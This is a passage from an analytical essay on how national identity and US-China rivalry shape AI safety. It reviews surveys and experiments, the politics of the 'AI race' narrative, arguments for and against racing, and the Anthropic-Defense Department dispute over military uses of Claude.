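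Later research partly supports the distinction between nationalism and patriotism. Mußotter reports that Blank and Schmidt analysed the answers of 571 Germans surveyed in 1996, and found that nationalism was associated with more hostility to outsiders and patriotism with less. However, they counted people as patriots if they were proud of things such as Germany's democratic institutions and social security system. This is a different attitude from loving one's country, so researchers who use the word "patriotism" for both may be describing different people. Some have used the same survey item, pride in one's nationality, to measure nationalism in one study and patriotism in another.

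Mußotter cites an experiment by Li and Brewer which showed that patriotism can turn into nationalism, especially when people feel threatened. If so, someone who is content for her country to share the lead in AI might want it to dominate once she believes a rival is about to overtake it.

Critics also suspect that people apply the labels "patriotism" and "nationalism" in their own favour. Michael Billig argued that people see their own side's loyalty as natural patriotism and other people's as nationalism. An American could easily describe a US lead in AI as protection and a Chinese lead as domination, and a Chinese official could say the reverse.

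Mußotter proposes separating attachment to the nation, to the homeland and to democracy. The third is relevant to AI because a person who is attached to democracy may fear that an authoritarian state will win the AI race without believing that her own nation is superior. Unlike a nationalist, who would mind losing to any country, she should be much less worried about losing to another democracy.

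### Three messages about an arms race

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) tested whether messages about a race with China could change Americans' views on AI policy. The Oxford researchers surveyed 2,000 adults through the polling company YouGov in June 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT.

All participants read that leading analysts said an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The researchers then randomly divided them into four groups of about 500. One group read nothing more, and each of the others read an additional message.

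The pro-nationalist message reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official, who compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.

The message about the risks of an arms race warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not fully understand or control, which could lead to accidents involving cyber and nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk's view that competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.

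The common-humanity message gave the same warning about accidents but cited the physicist Stephen Hawking instead of Musk. Hawking said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but that researchers could create AI "for the good of the world" if they managed it properly.

Participants then rated two statements, in random order, on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. One statement was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The table leaves out people who were neutral or didn't know.

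| Message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Pro-nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Risks of an arms race | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the message about the risks of an arms race had a statistically significant effect, and only on support for military investment. The share who agreed fell by about three percentage points and the share who disagreed rose by about six, a smaller change than Zhang and Dafoe's description of a 27 per cent decrease in agreement suggests. Excluding people who answered "don't know", the average answer on a scale from −2 to 2 fell from about 0.6 to 0.4, so the group still supported more military investment, but less strongly.

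Appeals to nationalism may still work despite this result. Everyone in the experiment, including the group that got no further message, had already read about an arms race with China, so the pro-nationalist message may have added little. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real effect of a few percentage points. And the message may have influenced some kinds of people without changing the average. The researchers couldn't check whether attachment to the United States or hostility to China made a difference, because they measured neither.

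The common-humanity message was also a weak test of whether people can identify with humanity as a whole. It had the same wording as the message about the risks of an arms race, including the same warnings about accidents, except for the final quotation. Only the arms-race message changed opinions, which may be because it quoted Musk's blunt claim that the race itself could cause a world war. Chance could also have played a part, because the researchers compared three messages on two questions.

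In the experiment, people who wanted more investment in military AI were hardly any less likely to want cooperation with China (the correlation between answers to the two statements was −0.05). Those who had read about the risks of an arms race were more likely to see a conflict between the two policies. Many voters may support both racing and cooperating until someone points out that one can interfere with the other.

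### Leading the world, and at what price

Americans have since had years to use the technology and hear about Chinese competitors. Recent poll results seem to conflict on whether they want their country to race, largely because the pollsters asked different questions.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) provides the strongest evidence of public support for a race. RAND, which often works for the US government, asked 2,000 adults how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing and using AI. On a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), 37 per cent chose 10, and 72 per cent chose 6 or higher. The numbers were almost the same when RAND asked respondents how concerned they would be if China became the leader.

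People who said they knew more about AI considered American leadership more important, but were no more concerned about a Chinese lead. RAND suggests that many Americans want their country to lead because they see opportunities in the technology, and that worries about a Chinese lead come from wider attitudes to China. This resembles the difference between wanting one's own side to do well and wanting the other to fail. But the survey link doesn't show that knowing more about AI makes people value American leadership, since people who like technology may both learn more about it and want their country to be good at it.

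Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports less public enthusiasm. In June 2026, 43 per cent of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI. Another 34 per cent called it somewhat important, and 22 per cent said it was not too important or not important at all. If "somewhat important" is roughly equal to a 6 or 7 on RAND's scale, the two surveys found much the same thing, so Pew's results may not mean that Americans lost interest after RAND's survey.

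Pew also asked which country was more advanced. China was named by 36 per cent of people and the United States by 12 per cent, while a third weren't sure. According to Amodei, however, the leading American companies are usually ahead. In the race models, a side that thinks it is slightly behind can have the strongest reason to take risks, so a mistaken belief that America is losing could increase support for racing.

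Fear of being behind does not explain the difference between the parties, though. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think that China was ahead, by 43 to 30 per cent, but only 34 per cent of Democrats gave great importance to American leadership, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. Republicans may care more because they are more nationalistic, as they were in the 1989 study, but they may also be more worried about military threats or more inclined to agree with a Republican president who talks about global dominance.

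Unlike RAND and Pew, the polling company Change Research asked people what they would give up for a lead in AI. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of the registered voters the company surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules on AI, even if that might mean ceding the lead to China. Republicans were less keen on regulation than Democrats, but more of them wanted it than opposed it, even at the risk of losing the lead.

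A year earlier, Change Research had asked about the two goals separately. Most voters supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down, and most also supported stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive. Suppose 70 of 100 voters want their country to lead and 75 want strict rules. At least 45 must then want both. Those voters can support both goals when asked about each separately, but must pick one in a forced choice.

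A poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that campaigns for the responsible use of AI, also found that safety was popular. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that more people supported guardrails on AI and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. The coalition had an interest in this result because AI threatens the livelihoods of many of the artists it represents. The comparison also doesn't show which goal people would choose if the two conflicted.

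| Poll | Who answered | What it asked | Result | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | How important is US leadership in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% chose 6 or higher | RAND, using its own income and donations |
| Swartz, March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | Separate questions about leading and about stricter rules | Majorities for both | Change Research |
| Jones, published March 2026 | Americans | How popular are guardrails, copyright protection and leading China? | Guardrails and copyright were more popular | Human Artistry Campaign |
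| Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the US might lose its lead to China? | Majority for stricter rules | Change Research |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important is it that the US is the world leader? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat | Pew Research Center |

The forced choice is the closest of these to the decision governments face, but it may exaggerate people's willingness to fall behind. "Potentially" losing a lead is a vague prospect, and respondents who doubt that regulation would help China can choose the rules without feeling that they are giving anything up. Respondents might answer differently if the question described a particular Chinese military advantage, and they might be more willing to accept losing the lead if it described a particular accident that the rules would prevent.

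A better survey would ask how many months of delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk, and randomly vary which country might overtake the United States. If people accepted a long delay when the rival was Britain but not when it was China, their wish to win would depend on the rival. That alone would not prove hostility, since a Chinese lead could be more dangerous for Americans. The survey would also need to measure patriotism, nationalism and beliefs about the military threat, to see which best predicted the answers. The published results of recent polls aren't broken down by these measures, so they show how many Americans want to lead but not how much of that wish comes from identity.

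### What Chinese respondents say

Much less is known about public opinion in China, and some of the best evidence comes from an unusual group, students at two elite universities whose graduates often go on to influential careers. In *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024.

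The students were optimistic about AI. Eighty per cent thought it would do more good than harm, and only 17 per cent agreed that it could eventually threaten the human race. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, they put AI last. More of them opposed a worldwide six-month pause on large AI systems (43 per cent) than supported one (35 per cent).

But about 85 per cent of the students thought that the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 61 per cent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. This could encourage an American who believes that China will never slow down, but students who think cooperation is necessary for safety may still be unwilling to give up an advantage for it. Corvino and Li did not ask whether the students wanted China to win.

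Students may also have been careful about what they said. Corvino and Li point out that people in authoritarian countries may fear the consequences of an honest answer. The survey was anonymous, but students had to submit their WeChat IDs to receive payment. Their answers about regulation and cooperation also matched the government's preferences. They may still have been sincere, especially as support for regulating AI is high in the United States too. The students' optimism about AI is probably more trustworthy than their support for cooperation, because Corvino and Li designed most of the other questions to be apolitical.

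Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025), in *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*, used an experiment to test more directly whether rivalry with the United States changes what people in China are willing to do. They reminded some Chinese internet users, chosen at random, of either the competition in AI or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. They then measured how willing people were to share personal data with private companies, the central government and local government.

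Reminders of the rivalry made people more willing to share their data with private companies. Lee and colleagues think nationalism was the likely reason, because the effect was stronger among men and people with a college education. They also conclude more broadly that such reminders can increase willingness to share data with the government.

Participants were more willing to give up privacy when reminded of a foreign rival. The researchers assigned the reminders at random, so the reminders probably caused the change. This is some of the closest evidence that a national rivalry can make people give up a protection. Privacy protects people who share their data, just as safety testing protects people a model might harm.

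It is less certain whether the reminders worked through nationalism. Men and graduates may differ from other people in many ways, such as how much they trust companies or how closely they follow technology news. The reminders also made people more likely to see data as a key input for Chinese companies' success in AI. People might have shared their data because they now thought it was useful, though they would still need a reason to want Chinese companies to succeed. Sharing data is also a personal sacrifice, unlike cutting safety work, which mostly puts other people at risk.

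The contrast with the American experiment does not show that Chinese people are more nationalistic, because Zhang and Dafoe asked about government policy, while Lee and colleagues asked what people would do with their own data. American sanctions had also already hurt well-known Chinese companies, and a reminder of that harm may affect people more than a leaked memo about a future threat.

*One Schema, Two Verdicts?* examines how people judge the technology itself. It begins with online discussions of a sanctioned domestic hardware company, a well-known foreign AI system and a celebrated domestic one. People carried stories of victimhood from the sanctions into their opinions of the foreign system, but discussed the domestic one in terms of breakthroughs and national pride. In a survey experiment, messages presenting foreign technology as a threat significantly reduced positive feelings about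 the foreign system.

The researchers then described an AI model as coming from the participants' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community, while keeping its performance the same. They conclude that people judged the model partly by its geopolitical identity. If regulators have the same tendency, they could examine a foreign model more strictly than a domestic one with the same flaws. They might also have good reasons to, since a foreign government could have access to the data people enter into the model.

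### Whether public opinion reaches the people who decide

These attitudes affect safety only if they influence someone who sets policy or spends money. Zhang and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that public opinion had not shaped much of the discussion about AI, though they expected it to become more influential.

RAND and Jones disagree about whether American policy on AI matches public opinion. RAND concluded that the two were in sync, at least for the time being, while Jones described a disconnect between voters and people in power. Both can be right, because RAND compared the government's aims with what people say about leading in AI, and Jones compared them with what people say about guardrails. Majorities support both leading and guardrails, so politicians can cite public opinion in favour of either racing or regulation.

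Research on military budgets gives some reason to think that public opinion can affect policy on a rivalry. Bartels (1994) mentions several studies of how Americans' views on defence spending influence policy. In a 1991 article, he estimated that public demand for more defence spending in 1980 added about 10 per cent to the Pentagon's 1982 budget. The demand came at a tense moment in the Cold War, and voters could judge their representatives by how they voted on the budget.

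Public opinion affects frontier labs less directly than it affects military spending. Congress votes on military spending every year, but no legislature votes on how much computing power OpenAI or Anthropic gives to its safety teams. Voters can press for laws that require testing, and politicians who fear losing votes may pass them. The Human Artistry Campaign claims that the issue of AI already changes how people vote, but a large majority in a poll doesn't establish this, because someone may want strict rules on AI and still choose a candidate based on taxes or immigration.

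Customers could punish a lab that cuts corners, or refuse to use a rival country's products. So far, national feeling does not seem to have stopped many Americans from using Chinese technology. RAND notes that DeepSeek's chat app became the most downloaded app in both major American app stores after its release in January 2025, and that a third of American adults reported using TikTok. Many of these people may worry about a Chinese lead in AI but think that one download won't affect it.

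Labs also hire from the public, so their staff could bring national attitudes to work. The polls are a poor guide to those attitudes. In Pew's survey, men and people with a degree were more likely than others to say that American leadership was very important, but adults under 30 were much less likely to say so than older people. These differences point in opposite directions for a young engineer with a degree. Many researchers at American labs also come from other countries, including China, and may have more than one national loyalty.

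A survey of lab staff and of officials who work on AI would be more useful than another national poll. Respondents could answer the questions about patriotism and nationalism, rate how dangerous a Chinese lead would be, and then choose between a faster release and a longer safety test. If nationalists chose the faster release more often than other respondents who saw the same danger, identity would probably be influencing their choice. Even then, a small group of executives might have more influence over such decisions than everyone else in the survey.

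Leaders can also influence the public. Donald Trump has said that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and Republican voters are the most likely to say that leading is important. They may have chosen a leader who shares their view, or they may have adopted the view because he holds it. Interviewing the same voters before and after a party's leaders changed their position on AI would help distinguish these explanations. If voters mostly follow their leaders, a poll that shows support for racing partly measures how well leaders have made the case for it.

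## How the story of a national race is made and what it does to policy

American politicians and executives who want to speed up AI development often argue that the United States is in a race with China and must win it. This race narrative appeals to national loyalty and fear of a rival, so it could be one of the main ways that national identity affects safety. But people may also repeat it because they have weighed the military risks, or because it helps them win a contract or defeat a regulation.

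### When defence looks like attack

Two countries can end up in a race that neither wanted. In international relations, a security dilemma arises when a state takes steps to protect itself and its rival sees them as a threat. Suppose one country builds a data centre to develop AI that can defend its power grid against hackers. Its rival can see the building but can't tell whether the AI inside will defend one grid or attack another. If the rival then builds its own data centre, the first country will think it was right to worry.

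The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that this dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when defensive weapons look like offensive ones. AI may meet both conditions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two countries could therefore disagree about which is stronger. Some analysts also fear that AI will favour attackers, for example by finding the submarines that carry a rival's nuclear missiles.

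The dilemma can arise even if neither side hates the other, but identity could make it worse. An official who sees his own country's loyalty as natural and a rival's as aggressive may judge the two countries' data centres the same way.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished three sources of danger:

- **Talk of a race, even if nobody is racing.** Leaders who think they are falling behind have less patience for debate about how to use AI well, and researchers may share less with foreign colleagues.
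- **An actual race, whoever wins it.** Developers may cut corners on safety, and conflict between the rivals becomes more likely.
- **A victory.** One group could end up with enormous power over everyone else.

Talk of a race can therefore do harm before any country changes its spending. Chatham House (2023) warned that a state in an aggressive race might ignore ethical principles if gaining an advantage seemed urgent enough. Or it might keep them only to get ahead, in which case its safety rules would last only while they helped it win.

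### Who has told the story, and why

American fears of losing an AI race go back to 2017. That year Vladimir Putin said that the country leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China set a goal of leading the field by 2030. *Killer Apps* (2019), an early critique from the American security think tank CNAS, argued that falling behind was less of a danger than a perceived race that would lead every country to deploy unsafe systems.

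Some American companies had already found the idea of a race useful. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about the misuse of users' data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The table gives other examples from the article.

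| Who warned about China | What they wanted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, 2017 | Billions of dollars in government funding for OpenAI | An intelligence official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch |
| Palantir and Scale AI, two military suppliers | A larger Pentagon budget for AI | The Pentagon's AI budget request grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won contracts |
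| A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google, 2021 | More research funding and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment | The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and equipment in October 2022 |
| A campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | The defeat of SB 1047, a Californian bill that required safety tests | The governor vetoed the bill |
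| OpenAI, 2025 | Faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules | The AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported faster construction and more government use |

The order of events doesn't prove that the warnings caused the decisions. Scale AI's $249 million deal with the Pentagon, for example, dates from 2022, but its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, warned Congress about Chinese spending in July 2023. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said he vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it focused on the largest models and ignored how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, so fear of losing to China did not stop California from regulating frontier labs.

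The link is strongest for the export controls. One of the officials behind them, Jason Matheny, had worked for Schmidt's commission. Axios reporters also found that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. These officials were not bidding for contracts, so they probably believed what they said. But they could have reached this view without national pride, because advanced chips have military uses and someone who cared only about preventing a war could want to keep them from a rival.

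People who agree that America must win have used the race to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. The administration has since allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under some conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the US government has not consistently tried to race.

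Nvidia and Anthropic each define victory in a way that suits their business, since export controls reduce Nvidia's sales and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to sell to companies under majority Chinese ownership. Turning away customers is better evidence of conviction than supporting export controls, which mainly hurt other companies.

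The critics of the race narrative also have connections, and they agree partly because they draw on the same research. Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and Rendall and colleagues rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that people associated with the United States created almost all of the narrative. Transformer also discloses that its main funder paid for two of the research centres that influenced Biden's policy, though it still criticises them.

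### The argument that a lead buys safety

The best argument for racing is about safety as well as power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay from June 2024. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to give whoever had it complete military dominance over those without it. He feared that it could also make totalitarian rule permanent. He argued that a healthy American lead would leave "room to maneuver", because the country could "cash in" part of that lead to make the technology safe.

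A country 12 months ahead, for example, could pause for six months of testing and still finish first, which a one-month lead would not allow. Aschenbrenner also hoped that America could use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

He called for a trillion-dollar investment in computing and energy, and soon afterwards launched a fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund now manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. He may have invested because he believed his argument, but he also stood to profit if others acted on it.

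Dario Amodei's version, in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, relies more on holding the rival back. He proposed that a group of democracies develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to advanced chips. Authoritarian countries could then share the economic benefits if they became democracies, or face a militarily superior alliance if they did not. Export controls have an advantage over simply hurrying because they can lengthen a lead without requiring American labs to cut their safety work.

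A government could find this reasoning convincing even if it took the danger of AI seriously. Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose racing in *The Manhattan Trap* but give an example of why a state might choose it. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will develop the technology, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. Going ahead then carries half the risk of holding back. Holding back becomes the better choice only if something, such as an agreement, lowers the chance of Chinese development below 10 per cent.

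Another argument for speed does not depend on who wins. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long period in which countries are unsure what AI can do and may misjudge each other. Faster development would shorten that period, but it would leave less time to agree on rules or learn how to control the systems. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition risks disaster.

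### How a lead can disappear

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that if China believed this too, it would have the same reason to fear an American system as America has to fear a Chinese one. It could then try to steal the technology or attack the data centres before the system was ready.

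This puts the leader in a difficult position. If spies can get into the American project, China can keep up and the lead shrinks. If they can't, China has more reason to use force. The United States could escape this problem if China did not understand what was at stake, but then it would have no need to race. The United States could try to hide its progress, but China could watch its energy use, chip supplies and researchers. China might also choose not to attack if it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety.

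Katzke and Futerman also argue that AI could give one country a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, since otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene. But the faster it improved, the less time researchers would have to develop ways of controlling it. A lead of several months might therefore allow much less safety work then than it would today. And if the United States did win safely, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the rest of the country, endangering the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

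Rendall and colleagues are less sure that China would attack. They think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. If an attack is unlikely, a well-guarded lead is safer than Katzke and Futerman suggest, though theft could still shrink it.

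China could also respond by racing harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, which Sacks relayed to Transformer, but it suggests how American talk of a race could weaken the people in China who want more caution.

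Supporters of racing often see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is greater than one in nine.

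Trust would not be enough, though, if a country valued winning alone at more than 10 points. Katzke and Futerman give winning alone a low value because they assume that states care most about survival and that winning alone risks war, loss of control or domestic tyranny. A nationalist may value it much more highly, and so reject an agreement that a patriot would accept, even if both trusted China equally.

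Trust in an agreement would have to come from checking compliance. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could do this because a superintelligence project would be large and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful, because better algorithms may eventually let people build such systems on widely available hardware. Both could be right at different times, in which case an agreement would be easiest to verify while the most advanced AI still needed enormous data centres.

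### Whether anyone has spent a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on what the leader does with the time it gains. The Manhattan Project is one discouraging precedent, because the United States continued it after the surrender of Germany, the rival that had prompted it.

The American government has not obviously used its lead in AI for safety either. Biden's 2023 executive order made developers report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. This took them some effort, but they did not have to wait. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and Sacks said that the model's success proved Trump right, because Biden had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same.

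Companies have done more. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about 12 to 23 per cent of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese models. Amodei announced it in the same essay in which he warned against letting authoritarian states build AI first, so someone can believe in a race with China and still slow down. But it is unclear whether the lead over China made the delay possible, because Anthropic was more likely to lose ground to OpenAI or Google.

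If one American company waits for six months, the country may still be ahead of China, but the company may lose its own lead over American rivals. Using a national lead for safety would therefore require the government to slow all the leading labs together, or the labs to agree to slow down. People who want a lead for safety should support common rules at home as well as export controls. Those who support only export controls may care more about having the lead than about using it for safety.

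A pause by the leader also affects the rival by giving it time to catch up. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, catching up can make a moderately hostile laggard more dangerous but a highly hostile one more careful, so a long pause could raise or lower the risk from a rival.

Researchers could check the safety argument by comparing how long each lab tested its models with how far ahead the lab was at the time. If labs tested for longer when they were further ahead, a lead would probably improve safety somewhat. If testing time stayed the same, labs would mostly be using the extra months to build more powerful models.

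### What China says it wants

People who argue for racing assume that China wants the same prize. In a passage quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, China's 2017 AI plan does call for AI to strengthen the economy, national defence and "comprehensive national power", and to serve "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". This appeals to national identity, and the mention of defence gives other countries some reason for concern.

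But the plan's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 is not the same as building superintelligence first. China's more recent AI+ Initiative does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, according to Transformer. It concentrates on spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with demographic change. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government's main economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in the state newspaper *People's Daily*.

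Translation can also make the two countries' goals look more alike than they are. The usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence is closer in meaning to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that surpasses people.

The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said that they want to build artificial general intelligence, as the American labs do. But Chinese scientists disagree about how to get there. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, doubts that ever larger language models are the right path. He and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that a general intelligence would need to interact with the physical world. If they are right, an American lead in language models may matter less than either government thinks.

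Specialists give different explanations for China's approach. Graham Webster of Stanford University sees a cultural difference, because he finds little in most Chinese discussion like the American story of one heroic lab taking humanity into a new era. The Lowy Institute's article describes Chinese policy as driven by a sense of national mission. The two views are compatible if the mission is to make China strong and prosperous, with AI as one of the means.

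Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, gives a more practical explanation. She says that spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry and plenty of specialised data. China also has fewer advanced chips and less capital to spend than the United States, so its restraint may come partly from a lack of means, and it might join a race for superintelligence if it had more chips. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, puts more weight on the government's aims, which he says have been practical for years. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one programme, as a state-led race would probably require.

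The evidence is limited because public plans would not reveal a secret military project, and a government that was behind would have reason to play down its ambitions. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not "yet" appear bent on racing, and they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. They also warn that China may feel forced to race if the American narrative takes hold.

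Even without a race to superintelligence, China is competing with the United States for economic and military power. But Lawfare argues that AI competition in general has no obvious finish line, and this applies to a contest over the use of AI throughout an economy. New military technologies have also tended to spread to other countries that could build them. If a country loses little by being a few months behind, it has less reason to skip safety tests to be first.

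### From the Action Plan to the dialogue with China

The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance. It recommends removing regulations, discouraging state AI laws, building data centres faster and buying more AI for the government, especially the military. It also supports research on controlling AI systems and government testing of the most advanced models for security risks, so the administration did not see all safety work as an obstacle.

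Security concerns can explain the tests and the military purchases. They explain the attack on state laws less well, since an untested model could also threaten American security. AI companies had asked for lighter regulation, and many Republicans support it in other industries, so the administration might have wanted it even without a Chinese rival.

The plan appeals more directly to national pride when it promises to win the race "just like we won the space race". The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* points out that the space race had clear milestones, such as the moon landing, that gave the public a sense of closure. AI keeps improving and has no such moment, so a government that wants to feel it has won may never feel it can slow down.

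Trump kept to this position in September 2026, when AI executives were calling for more caution. He said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Aschenbrenner had hoped the lead would allow time for safety measures, but Trump treated it as a reason to avoid them. His words don't show whether he was thinking of military danger, the industry's profits or the satisfaction of being first.

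On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. The accord covers internal safety controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company. He called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

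The accord shows that an administration committed to winning will support some safety measures, at least if they don't limit how fast companies can go. It may also serve the companies' interests. Hagendorff warned in 2019 that when an industry writes its own ethical commitments, it can give legislators the impression that binding laws are unnecessary. A lab could have signed the accord for this reason or out of concern for the public, and its promises would be the same. Its response when an auditor recommends delaying a valuable product would reveal more about its motives.

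Trump had also agreed on a new dialogue about AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, a few days before the accord. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the two leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese State Council's announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two announcements otherwise largely match. Both governments promise talks on risks and benefits, with another exchange by or in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

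Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has supported both competition and cooperation on AI. Earlier in 2026 he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. On 10 November he said that the dialogue between the United States and China should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the talks. He also warned that the countries' interests would not always coincide.

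A shared interest in security is enough to explain this cooperation. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese network by accident, China might mistake it for an attack, and a quick explanation could prevent a crisis. Neither government has to like the other or identify with humanity as a whole to want that. The channel also doesn't oblige either country to slow down, so neither gives up much in the race by agreeing to it.

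A government that cares about national prestige could find the channel harder to use, because reporting a serious incident would mean admitting to its main rival that it had lost control of one of its own country's systems. Officials who promptly reported incidents that the rival would not otherwise have found out about would be putting shared safety ahead of national pride. Using the channel only to complain about the rival's failures would do much less to build trust.

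## When a company's limits meet a government's demand for loyalty

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) clashed over how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. Each side said it was serving the country. The administration argued that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool, while Anthropic argued that two possible uses would be dangerous or undemocratic.

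### The two uses Anthropic refused

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin reconstructed the negotiations from emails and sworn statements. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gained clearance for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Department worth up to $200 million.

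Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Department's secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

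Amodei gave Anthropic's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a picture of every American's life. Amodei thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up with the technology.

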